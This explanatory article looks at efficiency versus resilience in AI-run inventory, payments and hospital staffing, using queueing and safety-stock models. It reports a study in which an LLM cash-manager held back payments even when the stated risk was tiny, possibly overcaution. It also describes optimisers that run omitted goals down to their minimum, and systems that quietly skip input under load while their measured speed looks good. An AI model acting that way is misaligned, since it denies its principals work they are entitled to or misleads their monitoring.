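# Efficiency versus resilience when AI runs logistics, financial markets and hospital beds

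## What do efficiency and resilience mean when AI runs daily operations?

Retailers, banks and hospitals decide many times a day how much stock to order, which payment to send first or how many beds to keep free. Software now makes or shapes many of these decisions. An operational decision system is software that repeatedly decides how an organisation uses its capacity, stock, money or staff. Organisations usually adopt one for efficiency, meaning output per unit of cost under normal conditions. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a disruption, recover from it and adapt. Spare stock, idle cash and empty beds may keep an organisation running through a disruption, even though they look like waste under normal conditions. Researchers in operations, computing and infrastructure disagree about whether greater efficiency has to reduce resilience.

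### The decision loop

An operational decision system runs in a loop. The software makes a forecast and a decision, the organisation acts on the decision, and the results become data for the next round. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, which stocks and sells over 100,000 products of its own on the shopping site Tmall. The software uses data on past sales, coming promotions and the season to set an order quantity for each product at each of about 20 warehouses. It typically does this every four or seven days, and the goods arrive five or seven days later. Sales and leftover stock then become training data, and Alibaba aims to retrain the software every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data.

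The feedback is incomplete. Once a product sells out, nobody can observe how many more customers wanted it, so Alibaba estimates the missing demand from when the stock ran out. The feedback also provides plenty of information about ordinary weeks but very little about rare events, because a 90-day window usually contains none.

### Four kinds of AI

A forecasting model estimates what will happen and leaves the decision to a person or another program. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for a UK teaching hospital from the records of 109,465 emergency department visits. The model uses the live record of each patient in the department to estimate the probability that the hospital will admit them. To forecast total admissions within a set time, it adds up these probabilities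 and allows for patients who have yet to arrive. The forecast was off by four admissions on average, so a bed manager who kept exactly the forecast number of beds free would run short on many days.

The NHS uses a tool with a longer horizon. It forecasts emergency admissions three weeks ahead, according to NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*. By December 2025 it had 170 active users a month across 50 organisations, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*. Managers liked it, but the government did not report a measured effect on waiting times.

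A mathematical optimiser searches for the decision that best meets a goal, such as lowest cost, within a list of constraints. The shoe company ECCO restocks its shops using a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation in which some quantities, such as pairs of shoes, must be whole numbers. INFORMS (2026), the professional association for operations research, reports that the program covered 536 shops in 27 countries in 2025. It automates nearly 300,000 orders a month and has cut key operating costs by 1.09%, or several million euros a year.

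An optimiser finds the best answer only to the problem as written, and the period covered is part of that problem. *Combinatorial and Computational Insights about Patient-to-room Assignment under Consideration of Roommate Compatibility* (2025) explains that if a hospital's program finds the best rooms for each new batch of patients in turn, the result over the whole period is often poor.

A reinforcement-learning policy is a decision rule, usually a neural network, that a computer has tuned by trial and error to earn a high score over time. Alibaba's ordering software is of this kind. Much of Alibaba's stock previously depended on a method called predict-then-optimise, which estimates demand and then works out the best order in a separate calculation. The new policy goes from data to order directly. The network produces a target stock level, and the order makes up the difference:

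order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0)

The score combines the stockout rate and turnover time. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with nothing left to sell. Turnover time is average leftover stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit stays in the warehouse. In one set of tests, Alibaba treated a 1% cut in the stockout rate as worth about two days of turnover time.

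When Alibaba extended the policy to most of its products in April 2025, turnover time fell by two days for domestic goods and one day for imports, with no distinguishable change in stockouts, compared with a simulation of the old software under that month's conditions. Alibaba estimated the reduction at 350 million yuan out of an assumed 5 billion yuan of stock, which saves about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. By October 2025 the policy controlled all of the company's more than one million product-warehouse combinations. These results are good evidence that the policy is efficient but little evidence of whether it is resilient, since both measures came from ordinary trading. Xie and colleagues warn that a policy trained on fixed delivery times may hold too little stock if delivery times become highly random.

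A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, set up to gather information, plan and take actions towards a goal. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model act as a bank's cash manager. Keeping idle dollars ready costs a bank money, but keeping too few ready delays payments. In the simplest test, the model had $10, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. It held back both small payments in all ten runs. It still did so in every run as the researchers lowered the stated chance of the urgent payment to 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs at 0.1%.

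The prompt didn't include a cost of delay, so the test doesn't show whether the model was prudent or too cautious. In eight of ten runs of a longer scenario, with stated costs and a 99% chance of incoming money in each of two periods, the same model set aside only $5 and relied on the incoming money for the rest. The size of the model's reserve depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

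Companies also combine these methods. Microsoft plans shipments for its cloud business using a system that combines machine-learning forecasts with an optimiser, and planners can ask a language-model assistant about the plan. INFORMS credits the system with halving cycle times.

### How much the software may do alone

A system can advise a person who makes the decision, act unless a person vetoes the action in time, or act alone, with people at most reviewing the results afterwards. The NHS forecasting tool only advises hospital staff, who still decide on shifts and beds. ECCO's 300,000 orders a month come to about 10,000 a day, far too many for people to review individually, so they can only review exceptions.

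Aldasoro and Desai use a finer scale for payment systems, with five levels: tool, assistant, operator, actor and agent. A tool raises alerts and answers queries, while the cash manager makes every decision. An agent runs the day's payments from end to end with minimal oversight. Their main experiments were at the assistant level, where the model recommends actions and a human carries them out.

British financial firms are mostly cautious about letting AI act on its own. The Bank of England published the regulators' survey in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the survey's detailed questions used AI agents to support decisions. About 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for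 certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year.

Those figures cover only AI agents, and much automation is older and simpler. Banks already let rule-based programs send small, non-urgent payments. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's survey covered all types of AI, and found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. This 2% is a share of uses, while the 2% above is a share of firms, so the match does not mean that nothing changed between the surveys.

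### Slack, buffers and related terms

Slack is capacity, time, stock or money not currently in use. A buffer is slack that someone keeps on purpose to absorb variation or shocks. Utilisation is the share of available capacity in use, so more slack means lower utilisation; for hospital beds the usual word is occupancy. Redundancy means having a second way to do the same job if the first fails. Robustness means performing acceptably across a stated range of conditions without having to change. Tight coupling means that an event in one part of a system quickly affects the other parts because nothing absorbs it.

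Suppose three warehouses each ship 100 cartons of medicine a day to local clinics. Each costs $1,000 a day to run, whether or not any cartons move, and gets a delivery from its supplier every morning. The lean warehouse has no backup. The stocked warehouse spends another $30 a day to keep 200 extra cartons. The two-supplier warehouse spends another $30 a day on a contract with a second supplier, whose cartons start arriving on the third day after a failure.

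| Warehouse | Cost per carton, normal day | Cartons lost if one delivery fails | Cartons lost if the supplier closes for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | $10.00 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stocked | $10.30 | 0 | 800 |
| Two-supplier | $10.30 | 100 | 200 |

The lean warehouse is the most efficient of the three, but it is tightly coupled to its supplier, so a lorry that breaks down in the morning leaves the clinics without medicine the same day. The stocked warehouse has a buffer that makes it robust to any interruption of up to two days. It has little resilience to a long closure, because it cannot recover once the cartons run out. The two-supplier warehouse has redundancy but no buffer. One missed delivery hurts it as much as it hurts the lean warehouse, but it copes with a long closure far better than either of the others.

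Suppose the lean warehouse had 50 cartons left over from a cancelled order. This slack would help in a bad week, but nobody decided to keep it and nobody would notice a risk in selling it. Redundancy can also be misleading. If both suppliers buy from the same factory, the second contract would not help when that factory burns down.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Balancing efficiency and resilience objectives in pursuit of sustainable infrastructure transformations* (Markolf, Helmrich and colleagues, 2022) treats robustness and redundancy as two traits of resilience, alongside diversity, flexibility and agility. By that definition, the stocked warehouse would count as partly resilient. The narrower definitions are useful because they show which kind of trouble a given precaution helps with.

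### Whether the two conflict

In *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, written in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi (2020) argued that economics and computing had both overvalued efficiency. Vardi cited the columnist William Galston's suggestion that decades of pursuing efficiency in American business may have left the world economy more exposed to shocks. Efficiency, on this account, comes from fitting an existing environment closely, while resilience comes from being able to adapt when it changes. In computing, Vardi wrote, students learn to analyse an algorithm by the time and storage it needs and by little else. Vardi's main analogy is with evolution. Simulated annealing, a search method that improves a solution by small random changes, generally beats methods that imitate sexual reproduction, yet animals reproduce sexually. One explanation is that sex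 favours genes that work in many combinations, which makes a species more adaptable. Vardi concedes that engineers have built fault-tolerant databases and networks for decades, but asks for the same care in the algorithms themselves. The column is a short opinion piece with no measurements, but its criticism applies to systems such as Alibaba's, where the score contains no term for disruption.

Markolf and colleagues also argue that efficiency and resilience often conflict. Standardisation and close connection make infrastructure cheaper to run in stable conditions, while variety and spare parts help when conditions shift. Close connections can also aid resilience, though, by speeding help to a damaged area. They add that managers can measure efficiency every day but can hardly see resilience until something goes wrong. Before the Texas blackouts of February 2021, those running the power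 system had not acted on recommendations for more reserve generation and better protection against cold, probably in part because the measures seemed too expensive.

A framework from research on cyber resilience puts both properties on one scale and leads to a more hopeful conclusion. It measures efficiency as a system's total cost divided by its output, for instance patients treated, so a lower figure means a more efficient system. Suppose managers add resources for resilience, such as a spare server, to only one of two identical systems. Output stays the same in both, so the system with the added resources has a higher cost per unit and is less efficient in the short term.

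When a disruption hits both systems, output in the unprepared one drops sharply and recovers slowly, while the prepared one loses less and recovers sooner. Repairs, lawsuits and lost customers also raise costs, more so where the damage is worse. Cost per unit therefore rises both because cost (C) grows and because output (F) falls. The framework measures resilience as the area under the output curve from the start of the disruption to recovery, which combines the depth and length of the fall in one number. A fair comparison needs the same time window for both systems, since a slow recovery would otherwise add area by lasting longer. The difference in efficiency is the area between the two curves of cost per unit.

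Over 100 days that include one ten-day closure, the lean warehouse spends $100,000 and ships 9,000 cartons, at $11.11 each. The two-supplier warehouse spends $103,000 and ships 9,800, at $10.51 each. Once the closure is counted, the more resilient warehouse is also the more efficient one. In this sense, the framework's proponents see no long-term conflict between efficiency and resilience. Their example is the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which cost English hospitals far more than the updates that would have stopped it.

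Most of the disagreement with Markolf and colleagues arises because they judge efficiency in stable conditions, while the framework also includes disruptions. Even over the long term, efficiency and resilience align only if disruptions are frequent or costly enough. If the ten-day closure happens less than about once every 277 days, the lean warehouse is cheaper even with the closure included. Repair costs and lost customers would shift that break-even point in favour of the second supplier, and a cheaper or milder closure would shift it back. Extra precautions also bring diminishing returns, so a fourth server adds much less protection than a second and is mostly an added cost.

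Finding the best level of investment would require knowing exactly which failures will occur and how the system would respond to each, with and without the investment. Nobody knows this, so the framework's proponents hold that managers can't compute the best investment exactly and have to work with probabilities. Records of past disruptions help with problems that recur, but not with new ones, such as malware that nobody has seen yet. Simulations, from table-top exercises with experts to detailed digital copies of the system, can cover new cases, but their results depend on the assumptions people put in. A warehouse manager who has never seen the supplier close has no observed closure rate to compare with the 277 days.

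## Why does spare capacity matter, and can better forecasts replace it?

It is hard to estimate how often suppliers will close, but most of the disturbances that slack absorbs are small and happen every day. Patients arrive in clusters, some cases take longer than others, and sales run above or below forecast. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives formulas for how much spare capacity this ordinary variation requires, and inventory theory does the same for stock. In both, better forecasts lower the requirement, but the formulas also show what managers give up if they then remove the slack.

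### Why queues grow so fast near full capacity

Consider a clinic with one doctor, where patients arrive at random and consultations average ten minutes. A new patient has to wait for everyone already there, at about ten minutes each. (The patient already with the doctor counts in full. Newcomers are more likely to arrive during a long consultation than a short one, and under the usual assumption about random lengths, the part still to come averages ten minutes too.) The number of people in the clinic equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each person spends there, a rule that mathematicians call Little's law. That time is the wait plus the consultation, so:

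wait = service time × arrival rate × (wait + service time)

Service time multiplied by arrival rate is the share of the day that the doctor is busy, which is the utilisation, u. This gives:

wait = u × (wait + service time)

wait = [u / (1 − u)] × service time

The wait grows so quickly because it appears on both sides of the first equation. When patients wait longer, more of them are still in the clinic when the next one arrives, so that patient waits longer too. At 90% utilisation, each extra minute of waiting adds another 0.9 minutes for later arrivals, then 0.81, and so on.

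Spare capacity also determines how fast the doctor can catch up. The doctor can see six patients an hour. At 90% utilisation, 5.4 arrive each hour, which leaves room for 0.6 more, so a backlog of three patients takes five hours to clear. At 95%, it takes ten. The doctor can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon.

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that covers other patterns of arrivals and service:

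wait = [u / (1 − u)] × V × service time

V measures variability. It is the average of two numbers, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for service times. Each number is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. V is 0 if patients arrive exactly on schedule and every consultation takes the same time, and 1 in the random clinic above. Near full capacity, halving the slack roughly doubles the average wait. With V = 1, the wait is 4 service times at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. In the clinic, those waits are 40 minutes, 90 minutes and more than three hours.

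### What happens when managers spend the gain

Suppose the clinic runs at 90% with V = 1, so patients wait 9 service times. It then buys an AI system that forecasts when walk-in patients will come, and staff book appointments into the gaps. If this halves V, the wait drops to 4.5 service times. Halving V is a generous assumption, because if consultation lengths stay as variable as before, V falls to 0.5 only when arrivals become perfectly even.

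Managers could keep the shorter wait. Or, since patients had put up with a wait of 9, they could cut the doctor's hours or take on more patients until the wait returns to 9. With V at 0.5, that happens when u / (1 − u) equals 18, or at 94.7% utilisation. The clinic then treats about 5% more patients per hour of the doctor's time, and on an ordinary day patients wait no longer than they originally did.

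Then demand rises by 5% and stays there.

| Clinic | Utilisation | V | Usual wait, in service times | Wait after a lasting 5% rise | Rise in demand that uses all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before forecasting | 90% | 1 | 9 | 17.2 | 11.1% |
| With forecasting, slack kept | 90% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 11.1% |
| With forecasting, slack removed | 94.7% | 0.5 | 9 | 94.5 | 5.6% |

The old clinic's wait rises from 9 to about 17 service times. The wait at the clinic that used its gain to run at higher utilisation rises to more than 94, because its utilisation reaches about 99.5%. The clinic that kept its slack has a shorter wait than the old one both before and after the rise, so forecasting doesn't itself make a clinic fragile. The last column matters more for large shocks. Forecasting lowers V, but only utilisation determines the point at which more patients arrive than the doctor can treat.

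These waits are steady-state averages, which assume that demand and capacity stay constant until the queue settles. Close to full capacity, settling takes a very long time. A wait of 94 consultations is nearly 16 hours, and the clinic would close for the night long before waits got that long. A 5% rise lasting one afternoon would do little harm in any of the three clinics.

In a short surge, the lack of slack does much less extra damage than one would expect from the steady-state figures, and most of that damage lies in the slow recovery. Suppose demand runs 20% above normal for 500 minutes, long enough for 50 consultations, and ignore random variation. The old clinic receives 8% more patients than it can treat and builds up a backlog of four patients, while the clinic without slack builds up almost seven. Once demand returns to normal, the old clinic clears its backlog in under seven hours,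 and the other takes nearly 22.

*Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) shows that steady-state formulas can be far off for a single shift. The study simulated an emergency department with enough patients to keep 100 nurses busy on average in the long run. A staffing rule that assumed a steady state scheduled 94 nurses in advance and called in about 21 more. For a shift that began with an empty department, a simulation-based search scheduled 38 nurses and called in about one more, at less than half the total cost. For a shift that began with 120 patients, the search chose 115 nurses, and the total cost was only about 10% lower than under the steady-state rule.

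The figure of 38 is too favorable because a calculation for one shift includes no penalty for patients still there at the end. When Yang and Shen simulated two consecutive shifts and carried unfinished patients over, the best plan used 42 nurses on the first and 78 on the second. A department can run short of staff for a few hours with little visible harm if the next shift has the capacity to catch up.

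### Why large units can run fuller

The clinic has one doctor, and its waits are much longer than those of a large unit at the same utilisation. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain this by comparing many separate queues, each with one server, to a single queue that all the servers share. A server is anyone or anything that does the work, such as a nurse, a bed or a computer. With separate queues, one server can stand idle while customers wait for another, which can't happen with a shared queue. Sharing capacity this way is called pooling.

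Pooling also helps because random ups and downs partly cancel out. If the load, meaning the average number of servers that the work keeps busy, is 100, then random fluctuations are about 10 in size, the square root of 100. If the load is 16, they are about 4, which is a much larger share of the total. This leads to the square-root staffing rule:

servers = load + β × √load

Managers choose β according to how much waiting they will accept. With β = 1, a load of 16 needs 20 servers, which are busy 80% of the time. A load of 100 needs 110 servers, busy 91% of the time, and a load of 400 needs 420, busy 95% of the time. In the first two cases, roughly a quarter of arrivals have to wait. Mathematicians derived the rule for very large systems, but *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) notes that it is also accurate for small ones, and applies it to nurses.

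No single utilisation figure is therefore safe for units of every size. If a manager sees the large unit running well at 91% and cuts the small one from 20 servers to 18, the small unit runs at 89% and more than half of its arrivals have to wait. Merging units does save servers. Four separate units with a load of 25 each need 120 servers in total, while one merged unit needs 110.

The saving leaves larger units less able to absorb a lasting rise in load, which the rule does not account for. The unit with 20 servers can take a 25% rise before it runs out of capacity, the unit with 110 can take only 10%, and the one with 420 only 5%. Pooling protects against random fluctuations that cancel out, but not against a flu season that sends more patients to every department at once.

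Emergency departments face a lot of this second kind of variation. *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing* (Hu, Chan and Dong, 2025) describes arrival rates that change unpredictably from shift to shift, with weather or a bad strain of flu. In the paper's model, the size of these changes is the average rate raised to a power, α. At α = 0.5, they are about as large as ordinary random fluctuations, and the square-root rule still works tolerably. Hu, Chan and Dong estimated α at 0.769 using data from a New York hospital. For an average load of 100, that implies swings of about 35, while the square-root rule provides for swings of 10.

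Handling equipment failures requires another kind of slack. Made of Bugs' *Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, a blog post about software systems, describes services that run on several machines and move the work to the others when one fails. This works only if the others have spare capacity. Each machine can be at most 50% busy if there are two, 75% if there are four and 90% if there are ten. A utilisation target means little unless managers also state the size of the unit and the disturbance the slack is meant to absorb.

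### What safety stock covers

Warehouses have a similar rule. Safety stock is a buffer of goods that covers errors in forecasting demand while an order is on its way. The standard formula is:

safety stock = service factor × forecast error × √(lead time)

The forecast error is the standard deviation of daily errors, and the lead time is the number of days between an order and its delivery. The service factor depends on how often managers will accept running out. A factor of 1.65 means stock lasts until the next delivery about 95% of the time. As in staffing, the square root appears because, if errors on different days are independent, days when sales exceed the forecast partly offset days when they fall short.

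A warehouse that ships an average of 100 cartons of medicine a day, with a forecast error of 20 cartons and a lead time of four days, needs 1.65 × 20 × 2 = 66 cartons of safety stock. If an AI forecast halves the error, the warehouse can give clinics the same protection with 33 cartons, and in this sense information has replaced half of the buffer.

Now suppose the supplier closes for ten days and the warehouse needs 1,000 cartons from elsewhere. The old safety stock lasts about two-thirds of a day and the new one about a third. Raising the service factor to 3.09, for 99.9% protection, would increase the old stock to only 124 cartons, little more than a day's supply. The formula assumes that the order is on its way. Even an accurate demand forecast can't show whether the supplier's factory will be open, so sizing a reserve for a closure needs other methods. Some planners hold back part of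 their safety stock even during a disruption. *Optimal Reactive Operation of General Topology Supply Chain and Manufacturing Networks* (2024) explains that they do this because the stock is there mainly to cover uncertain demand, which continues while the supplier is closed.

Managers also run into trouble when they measure ordinary variation and the risk of disruption with one number. *The Importance of Decoupling Recurrent and Disruption Risks in a Supply Chain* (Chopra, Reinhardt and Mohan, 2007) gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 units in each of 20 periods. Deliveries average 86 units with a standard deviation of 38.6, mostly because three of them failed completely. The other 17 averaged 101 units with a standard deviation of 11.9. With a service factor of 1.65 and a lead time of one period, the combined standard deviation gives a safety stock of 64 units. That is about three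 times what the ordinary variation requires, but still 36 units too few to cover a failed delivery.

The mistake also affects the choice of supplier. In the model of Chopra and his co-authors, a buyer can order from a cheap supplier that sometimes fails and pay to reserve capacity with a more expensive one that never does. As failures become more likely, a buyer who treats all variation alike orders more from the cheap supplier, as if to make up for small deliveries. A buyer who separates outright failures from ordinary variation in delivery size orders less from it and relies more on the reliable one, because a larger order doesn't help when the whole delivery fails. Ordering software that uses a single measure of variation for all its delivery records would make the same mistake as the first buyer in every order.

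### The case that information can replace slack

Organisations keep slack because they don't know what is coming. If they knew, they could move people, stock or work to the right place in time, and would need less slack. In the safety-stock formula, smaller everyday forecast errors mean that less spare stock is needed. The more ambitious claim is that early warning, combined with a way to reroute work or draw on a shared reserve, can do most of what slack does.

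The strongest theoretical support comes from *Queuing with future information* (Spencer, Sudan and Xu, 2012). In its model, jobs arrive at a server that can handle, say, 0.9 jobs per minute. A manager can send up to 0.1 jobs per minute on average to an outside resource that deals with them at once, such as a cloud computing provider. Total capacity is therefore one job per minute. Spencer, Sudan and Xu examine what happens to the queue as arrivals approach that rate and the slack disappears.

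A manager who can't see ahead does best by redirecting jobs once the queue reaches a set length. As slack disappears, this length has to rise, and the average queue grows without limit. The paper's formula gives an average queue of roughly 44 jobs when arrivals are at 99% of total capacity and 66 at 99.9%. A manager who knows all future arrivals and service times can redirect jobs before a busy spell builds up, without using up the allowance on queues that would have cleared by themselves. The average queue then levels off at nine jobs, however little slack remains, which the clinic formula seemed to rule out.

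Spencer and colleagues proved that it is enough for the manager to see a limited way ahead, although this look-ahead has to lengthen as the system gets closer to full. Xu (2015), in *Necessity of Future Information in Admission Control*, then proved that a look-ahead of about this length is also necessary. A somewhat shorter one loses most of the benefit. Walton and Xu (2021), in *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues*, describe this as a sharp boundary between having enough information and having too little. They also point out that the kind of information matters. A rough idea of who will arrive in the next two minutes can be more useful than a very precise estimate of the day's average.

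Real forecasts are far less accurate than these proofs assume, but a hospital simulation suggests that rough ones can replace a good deal of spare capacity. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) studies boarding, the time admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a ward bed. Staff usually request a bed only after a doctor decides to admit the patient. In the simulation, which used 2019 data from a large emergency department in North Carolina, software estimated every hour how many current patients would need a bed and requested beds before doctors decided whom to admit.

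Under the usual practice, boarding averaged 248 minutes and no prepared bed stood empty. Requesting a bed for every patient in the department cut boarding to 77 minutes, but each prepared bed then stood empty for almost six hours on average. The best forecast-based policies reached about the same boarding time with beds empty for about 95 minutes, so the forecasts replaced nearly three-quarters of the idle bed time. These forecasts were crude and only sorted patients into two groups, one with an 8% chance of admission and one with a 58% chance. But errors about individual patients cancel out when the software adds up the forecasts for a whole department.

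This benefit depends on a shared reserve of beds. The main simulation assumed that any admitted patient could use any requested bed, and the benefit was smaller when only 70% of patients could. In the health system Cheng and colleagues worked with, the share of emergency admissions that went to general medicine, where beds are most interchangeable, ranged from 16% at a specialised academic hospital to 70% at a large non-academic one.

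Staffing offers similar gains if managers can act on late information. Hospitals set most nurse shifts weeks ahead and can add "surge" nurses at higher pay shortly before a shift. In simulations, Hu, Chan and Dong's forecast-based plan cut annual nurse costs by 10–16% while keeping average waits below 30 minutes. Yang and Shen found that the option to add nurses late was worth almost nothing when the variability of the arrival rate and the cost of waiting were low, but lowered total cost by up to 19% when both were higher.

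Early warning can also help with rare events. In Europe, pilots break off one to three of every 1,000 landing approaches, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Air traffic controllers now react after a go-around has begun, sometimes when they have already cleared another plane for take-off. Hernández (2022), in *Efficiency versus Resilience*, describes SafeOPS, a European project that would use AI to predict go-arounds so that controllers have time to keep the planes apart. False alarms would reduce runway capacity somewhat, but Hernández calls the loss negligible compared with the planned growth in traffic.

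The best-known industrial example, which did not involve AI, is a fire in March 2000 that damaged a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque. The plant supplied both Nokia and Ericsson. According to Chopra and his co-authors, Nokia learned of the coming shortage within three days and got chips from other suppliers. Ericsson bought those chips only from that plant, so it had to stop production and lost $400 million in sales.

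### Where the argument breaks down

Nokia's early warning was valuable because Nokia had other suppliers to call. Ericsson would have gained much less from the same news. The theoretical result also depends on having a backup, since the manager in Spencer and colleagues' model can always send work to an outside resource that responds at once. Information makes a reserve more useful, but somebody still has to keep the reserve and be able to reach it in time.

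Cheng and colleagues also simulated a six-week epidemic in which arrivals in the two main patient groups climbed to 37% above normal. The forecast-based policies, though tuned for ordinary conditions, still did much better than the usual practice. But the simulated hospital also expanded from 337 beds to 400 five days into the epidemic, as hospitals do when they cancel planned surgery and open temporary wards. The result shows that forecasts help a hospital use its extra beds well, but not that it could have managed without those beds.

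Some shocks come with no warning that a forecasting model could use. In autumn 2004 the United States lost 46 million doses of flu vaccine to bacterial contamination at Chiron, one of only two suppliers. A perfect forecast of vaccine demand would not have replaced the lost doses. Canada has a far smaller population but bought from more suppliers and avoided the shortage.

Even a correct warning can come too late for people and equipment to respond. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) describes a simulated intensive care unit where extra nurses take two hours to arrive. Over one day during a surge, the unit was short by 35 nurse-hours under a policy that reacted only to visible shortages, and by 24 under a policy that used predictions of which patients would get worse. The predictions helped, but about two-thirds of the shortage remained.

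*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month pilot in which the same problem arose, in an emergency department with about 250 patients a day. A model forecast demand the day before each shift and recommended how many surge nurses to call in. The average number of surge nurses on duty fell from 10.0 before the pilot to 7.5 during it, and staffing cost $162 less per hour after adjustment for patient numbers and other factors. The average wait rose from 29 to 33 minutes. Total time in the department and the share of patients who left without being seen didn't change significantly.

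The department used 7.5 surge nurses during the pilot, down from 10 before it, but a shortage of nurses may explain much of the drop. Nursing managers reported that they could not find enough people for 41% of day shifts. On the 69 days for which the researchers compared staffing with the model's recommendations, the department was short by 3.5 nurses on average, and patients waited about two minutes longer for each missing nurse. If those days were typical, the model recommended about 11 surge nurses (7.5 plus 3.5), so following the forecasts might have required slightly more slack than the old method. The forecasts do seem to have put nurses on the right shifts, since staffing followed patient numbers more closely than before.

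Finally, the benefit of better forecasts depends on how managers use the gain. Made of Bugs concedes that some improvements are free, especially in untuned systems, and that a better design can improve both efficiency and resilience. Forecasting in the clinic was this kind of improvement until managers raised utilisation to 94.7%. They could have used part of the gain safely. Up to about 92.5% utilisation, the clinic with forecasting still has a shorter wait than the old clinic, both on ordinary days and after a lasting 5% rise in demand. For a 10% rise, the limit is only about 90.4%, so managers have to keep nearly all of the gain as slack if they want the clinic to handle a shock of that size as well as it did before.

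## How does an optimiser remove slack that nobody told it to remove?

When an organisation lets an optimiser decide how much slack to keep, the slack can disappear without any manager choosing to cut it. Suppose a warehouse can keep up to 20 reserve units, at a cost of 1 each per day. A shock removes 20 units from one day's supply, and each missing unit costs 200. A reserve unit therefore pays for itself only if the daily chance of a shock is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

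| Daily chance of a shock | Average daily cost with no reserve | Average daily cost with 20 reserve units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 40 | 20 |

An optimiser that estimates the chance at 0.2% keeps no reserve, for an expected saving of 12 a day. If the true chance is 1%, it should keep all 20 units, and keeping none costs the warehouse an extra 20 a day on average. The optimiser keeps either all the units or none, because every unit has the same cost and the same benefit, so lowering the estimate from 0.6% to 0.4% removes the whole reserve. Keeping no reserve also looks right on 99 days out of 100, when the warehouse saves 20, but the warehouse loses 4,000 on the other day.

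### When the objective leaves resilience out

This optimiser's objective includes the cost of a missing unit, which many objectives omit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general case. It describes the world as a list of attributes that people value, which for a warehouse might be output, low cost and readiness for shocks. People always prefer more of each, but resources are too limited for all of them to rise together. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give the software a score that counts only some of the attributes, and the software keeps changing the world to raise that score.

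Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. While readiness is above its minimum, the software can lower it slightly, put the freed resources into output and get a higher score, so the process has not yet settled. The software can do this without an instruction to cut readiness, or even any data about it, as long as it controls resources that readiness and output both use.

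The minimum might still be acceptable, but a further theorem shows that, under two conditions, the total value to people eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the score includes. The first condition is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can cause this, because each further gain in output is worth less while the sacrifice it requires does not shrink. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough for total value to drop that low.

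The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the score that the system optimises includes only the first two. Total value to the designers rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the score includes, so early success is weak evidence that an objective is safe.

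In the warehouse, an optimiser whose objective has no term for missing units would cut the reserve to zero, as the first theorem predicts. The second theorem's unlimited loss doesn't occur here, because the reserve can't fall below zero and the loss from one shock is at most 4,000. Losses could grow much larger where a shortfall accumulates, as with postponed maintenance. An optimiser using Alibaba's score would not cut stock to zero, because the score penalises stockouts and so favours keeping enough stock to cover ordinary variation.

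The model also assumes that the software keeps optimising the same score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can prevent the loss if they revise the score often enough and the software wastes no resources. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records reviewers' concern about how far the results apply to real systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an imperfect measure doesn't always become harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always hurt the real goal. The outcome depends on the measure and the choices open to the software.

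Recent work shows that useful attributes are left out in practice. *SkillChain-Gym* (2026) reviews studies of reinforcement learning for supply chains and finds that they model stock, delivery times, costs and sometimes disruptions, but not workers' skills. A policy from such a study can't account for the value of a worker who knows a second job, although that worker may keep a production line running when a colleague is ill. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI systems already in use. Under heavy load, some systems with strict response-time limits skip part of their input data. Response times stay good while decisions get worse, and staff notice only if they compare two separate monitoring systems.

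### When the data contain few disruptions

Even if the objective counts missing units, the optimiser still needs an estimate of how often shocks happen. If the true daily chance is 1%, a 90-day record contains no shock about 40% of the time. Suppose the optimiser uses the frequency in the latest 90 days and updates it daily. After a shock, its estimate is at least 1.1%, so it keeps all 20 units. Once 90 days pass without another shock, the estimate drops to zero and so does the reserve. The warehouse would then have no reserve for about 40% of shocks.

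A reserve that works can also hide the need for it. If the warehouse has 20 spare units during every shock, the sales records show no shortage. Software trained only on those records would estimate that shortages almost never happen, and would treat the reserve as waste.

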